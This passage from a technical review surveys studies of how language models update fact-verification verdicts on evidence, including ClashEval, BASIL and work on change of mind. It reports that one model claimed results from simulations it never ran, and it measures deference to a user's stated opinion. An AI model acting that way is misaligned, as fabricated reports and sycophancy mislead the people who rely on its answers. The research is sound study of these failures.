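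The entropy H is 0 for a probability of 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at 0.5. Suppose the probability without evidence is always 0.9, so the JSD is 0. With the evidence, half the runs give 0.9 and the other half 0.3. The average is 0.6, and the JSD is 0.97 − 0.68, or about 0.30. The program keeps the verdict without evidence if the evidence raises the JSD by more than a threshold, which was between 0.06 and 0.08 in the experiments, so it would keep that verdict here.

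In one test, each claim appeared once with accurate evidence and once with false evidence, with five runs per condition. This method had the highest accuracy for four of six models and the second highest for the other two. The improvement was largest for Mistral 7B, which reached 57%, compared with 50.5% for the best of eight rival methods. For GPT-4o-mini, the method was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than asking the model whether the evidence was correct.

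None of those rival methods ignores the evidence altogether. In the main PAVE test, Qwen3-32B was right on 88% of the claims without evidence, but on only 63% with the remedy. GPT-4o-mini was right on 64% without evidence and 61% with the remedy. If the claims in the two tests are comparable, both models would have done better without evidence. This would not hold for an ordinary search, where far fewer than half the passages are false.

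With a fixed prompt and a one-word answer, the model's probability of "True" should be the same in every run, so both divergences would be zero. The reported values for one claim ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, so the measure depends on variation from some other source. A second version of the method avoids this problem by sampling verdicts and using the entropy of the share of "True" answers. It also works with models that don't return token probabilities. Stability is still an imperfect guide to correctness, since a convincing false passage can make a model answer wrongly every time.

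### Documents that contain the answer

In an earlier test, *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found that models responded very differently to accurate evidence. They asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. Each question came with a document that contained either the right answer or an altered one. When a model's own answer was wrong and the document was right, the model adopted the document's answer 79 to 90% of the time. When the model was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

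The models' priors had some influence. When the probability of a model's own answer was 10 percentage points higher, the model was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. Models were also less likely to accept a document if its answer had been altered drastically. When GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, it answered 20 mg from memory, although the right answer was 30 mg. It accepted a document that said 45 mg, but when the document said 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

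Wu and colleagues used this influence to choose between the two answers. Answers based on a document nearly always had high probabilities, so comparing raw probabilities would have favoured the document. They instead ranked each probability against others of the same type and picked the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, but it also rejected more correct documents.

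GPT-4o adopted 90% of the accurate answers in ClashEval's documents, while accurate evidence corrected only 25% of GPT-4o-mini's confident errors in PAVE. Besides the difference in models, ClashEval's documents state the answer, whereas a PAVE passage may be only indirectly relevant to the claim. Many of the wrong answers in ClashEval were also little more than guesses, as GPT-4o answered only 9% of the news questions correctly without a document.

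ClashEval's standard prompt instructs the model to use the document, while PAVE's also instructs it to use its own knowledge. When Wu and colleagues told a model to rely strictly on the document, it followed the document more often than when they told it to use its judgement. A developer can therefore change how much a model relies on the document rather than its prior by changing one sentence of the prompt, but the change applies whether the document is accurate or false.

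### Does confidence change as Bayes' rule requires?

PAVE and ClashEval mainly count changed answers. Other studies measure how far the model's confidence moves. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, started from three requirements: supporting evidence should raise the probability of a hypothesis, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

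| Passage | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73.0% |
| Accurate | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Accurate, with false sentences added | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| False | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Taken from another question | 0.861 | 70.0% |

Only the first requirement held consistently. The irrelevant passage lowered confidence at least as much as the false one, and GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern more strongly. If the confidences are read as probabilities, the fall from 0.925 to 0.861 halves the odds, but a passage from a randomly chosen question has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave them unchanged. Searches often return irrelevant passages, so removing these before verification may prevent some of this error.

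In this experiment, however, the stated confidence refers to whatever answer the model gives, and a false passage can change that answer. If a model switches from one answer at 0.9 to another at 0.9, its confidence appears unchanged even though the probability of the first answer has dropped sharply. Kim and colleagues found no consistent fall in confidence after false evidence, and switched answers may partly explain this. Fact verification avoids the problem if the system always records the probability that the same claim is true.

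*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) kept the hypothesis fixed and asked each model for five probabilities, including the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence (the prior) and after it (the posterior), and the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the posterior consistent with the model's other answers. The root-mean-square difference between this posterior and the one the model stated was 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.45 for Mistral 7B.

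The main purpose of BASIL is to separate deference to a user from reasonable use of the user's opinion as evidence. The program asks for the posterior three times: without any opinion, with the opinion of a named third person, and with the same opinion introduced by "I believe". If the opinion counted only as information, the last two answers should be the same. The table gives the change in the logarithm of the odds:

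| Model | Effect of a third person's opinion | Extra effect when it is the user's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

Starting from 0.50, the total effect would raise Claude Haiku 4.5's probability to 0.54, GPT-4o-mini's to 0.60 and Llama 3.2 1B's to 0.76. Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift would also occur with a stranger's opinion, so not all of it is deference. The tasks were predicting how conversations end and judging whether actions are moral or culturally acceptable, and opinions may carry less weight on questions of fact.

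Atwell and colleagues also found that recalibrating only the prior made the models' probabilities less consistent. The posterior has to change with it:

corrected posterior odds = posterior odds × (recalibrated prior odds / raw prior odds)

In the Derna example, the raw prior led to posterior odds of 108:1. Recalibration lowered the prior odds from 9:1 to 2:1, and multiplying 108 by 2/9 gives posterior odds of 24:1, the same as starting from the recalibrated prior. The formula is useful when the verifier returns only a posterior, provided that it used the raw score as its prior.

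### What reasoning and code add

Kim and colleagues and Atwell and colleagues mostly tested older or smaller models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models with and without written reasoning. In one task, a model had to use experimental results to work out which of eight invented types a protein was. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and the exact chances of each result, so the researchers could calculate the correct posterior.

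None of the five models updated reliably when tested without reasoning. The newer ones often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as a program that applied Bayes' rule.

A harder version required a simulation instead of a formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but, when it couldn't run code, reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and produced an almost correct posterior.

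This is consistent with the earlier failures because the protein task supplies the likelihoods. In fact verification, the verifier has to estimate how much more probable a passage is if the claim is true than if it is false, and a bad estimate leads to a bad posterior even when the arithmetic is correct. Filbry and colleagues tested something closer to this with Twenty Questions, where the program calculated the correct posterior from the model's own estimates of how well each answer fitted each animal. Reasoning brought the models much closer to this posterior, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This shows that a model can combine its own estimates correctly, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

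PAVE asked models for a one-word verdict without an explanation, so its results may understate what a current reasoning model can do with the same passages. Testing such a model on PAVE's claims would show whether a model that updates better on evidence also resists false evidence better.

### Does stating a verdict first bias the next one?

A system can ask for the prior score in the same conversation where the model later reads the evidence, or in a separate one. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how an earlier answer affects a later one. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and then answered again. The researchers either left the first answer visible or replaced it with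 "xx".

After receiving advice, the model changed its first answer in 13% of cases when it could see that answer and in 33% when it could not. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the model changed it in 39% of cases with the answer visible and 85% with it hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them. Seeing the first answer raised the model's confidence even when the advice contained no information, leaving it 0.21 too high on average. With the answer hidden, the average error in confidence was close to zero.

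Simple copying doesn't explain the effect. When the researchers replaced the model's right answer with a wrong one in an easier task, choosing the even number from a pair, the model corrected it in 75% of cases. The effect also disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Gemma 3 12B seems to favour an answer because the answer appears to be its own. This is consistent with Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, who found that models are more confident in their own answers.

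Hiding the first answer doesn't produce correct updating, though, because the model then gives contrary advice too much weight. Under Bayes' rule, an adviser who is right 70% of the time should change the model's mind only if its confidence is below 0.70. Gemma 3 12B's actual thresholds were much higher:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Threshold under Bayes' rule | Confidence below which the model usually switched |
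|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The model usually followed advice that was no better than a coin toss (50% accurate) when its confidence in its first answer was below 0.77. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. When the model could see its first answer, a bias towards that answer and the overreaction to contrary advice partly cancelled out. After contrary advice, confidence in the first answer was 0.09 too high when that answer was visible and 0.30 too low when it was hidden.

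Kumaran and colleagues tested short pieces of advice, not documents. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025) tested 19 models and similarly found that their later evaluations may favour their initial choices. PAVE's low correction rates need another explanation, because the verifier never saw its first answer. Sun and colleagues asked for the verdicts with and without evidence in separate prompts.

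Models give less consistent probabilities when they are asked in separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked models for probabilities of related events, such as an outcome and its alternatives. In almost every comparison, more than half the sets of answers from separate conversations broke a basic rule of probability. Within one conversation, this happened in 10% of the sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 1 of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. But a model can achieve this consistency by fitting its later answers to its earlier ones, so an error in the first answer would carry over to the rest.

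It is safer to get the prior score in a separate call. The program can store the score and combine it with the evidence later, so the verifier's prompt doesn't need to include the first verdict. The verifier could still overreact to contrary evidence, and the developer has to measure this risk on labelled claims with both accurate and misleading passages.

It is still unclear whether a stated verdict also biases the model's search for evidence, because these experiments supplied the advice or evidence to the model. A model that has just written "False" might search mainly for refutations of the claim. A developer can test this by having the model write search queries for the same claims after a stated verdict and in a new conversation, then comparing how many of the retrieved passages contradict the first verdict.
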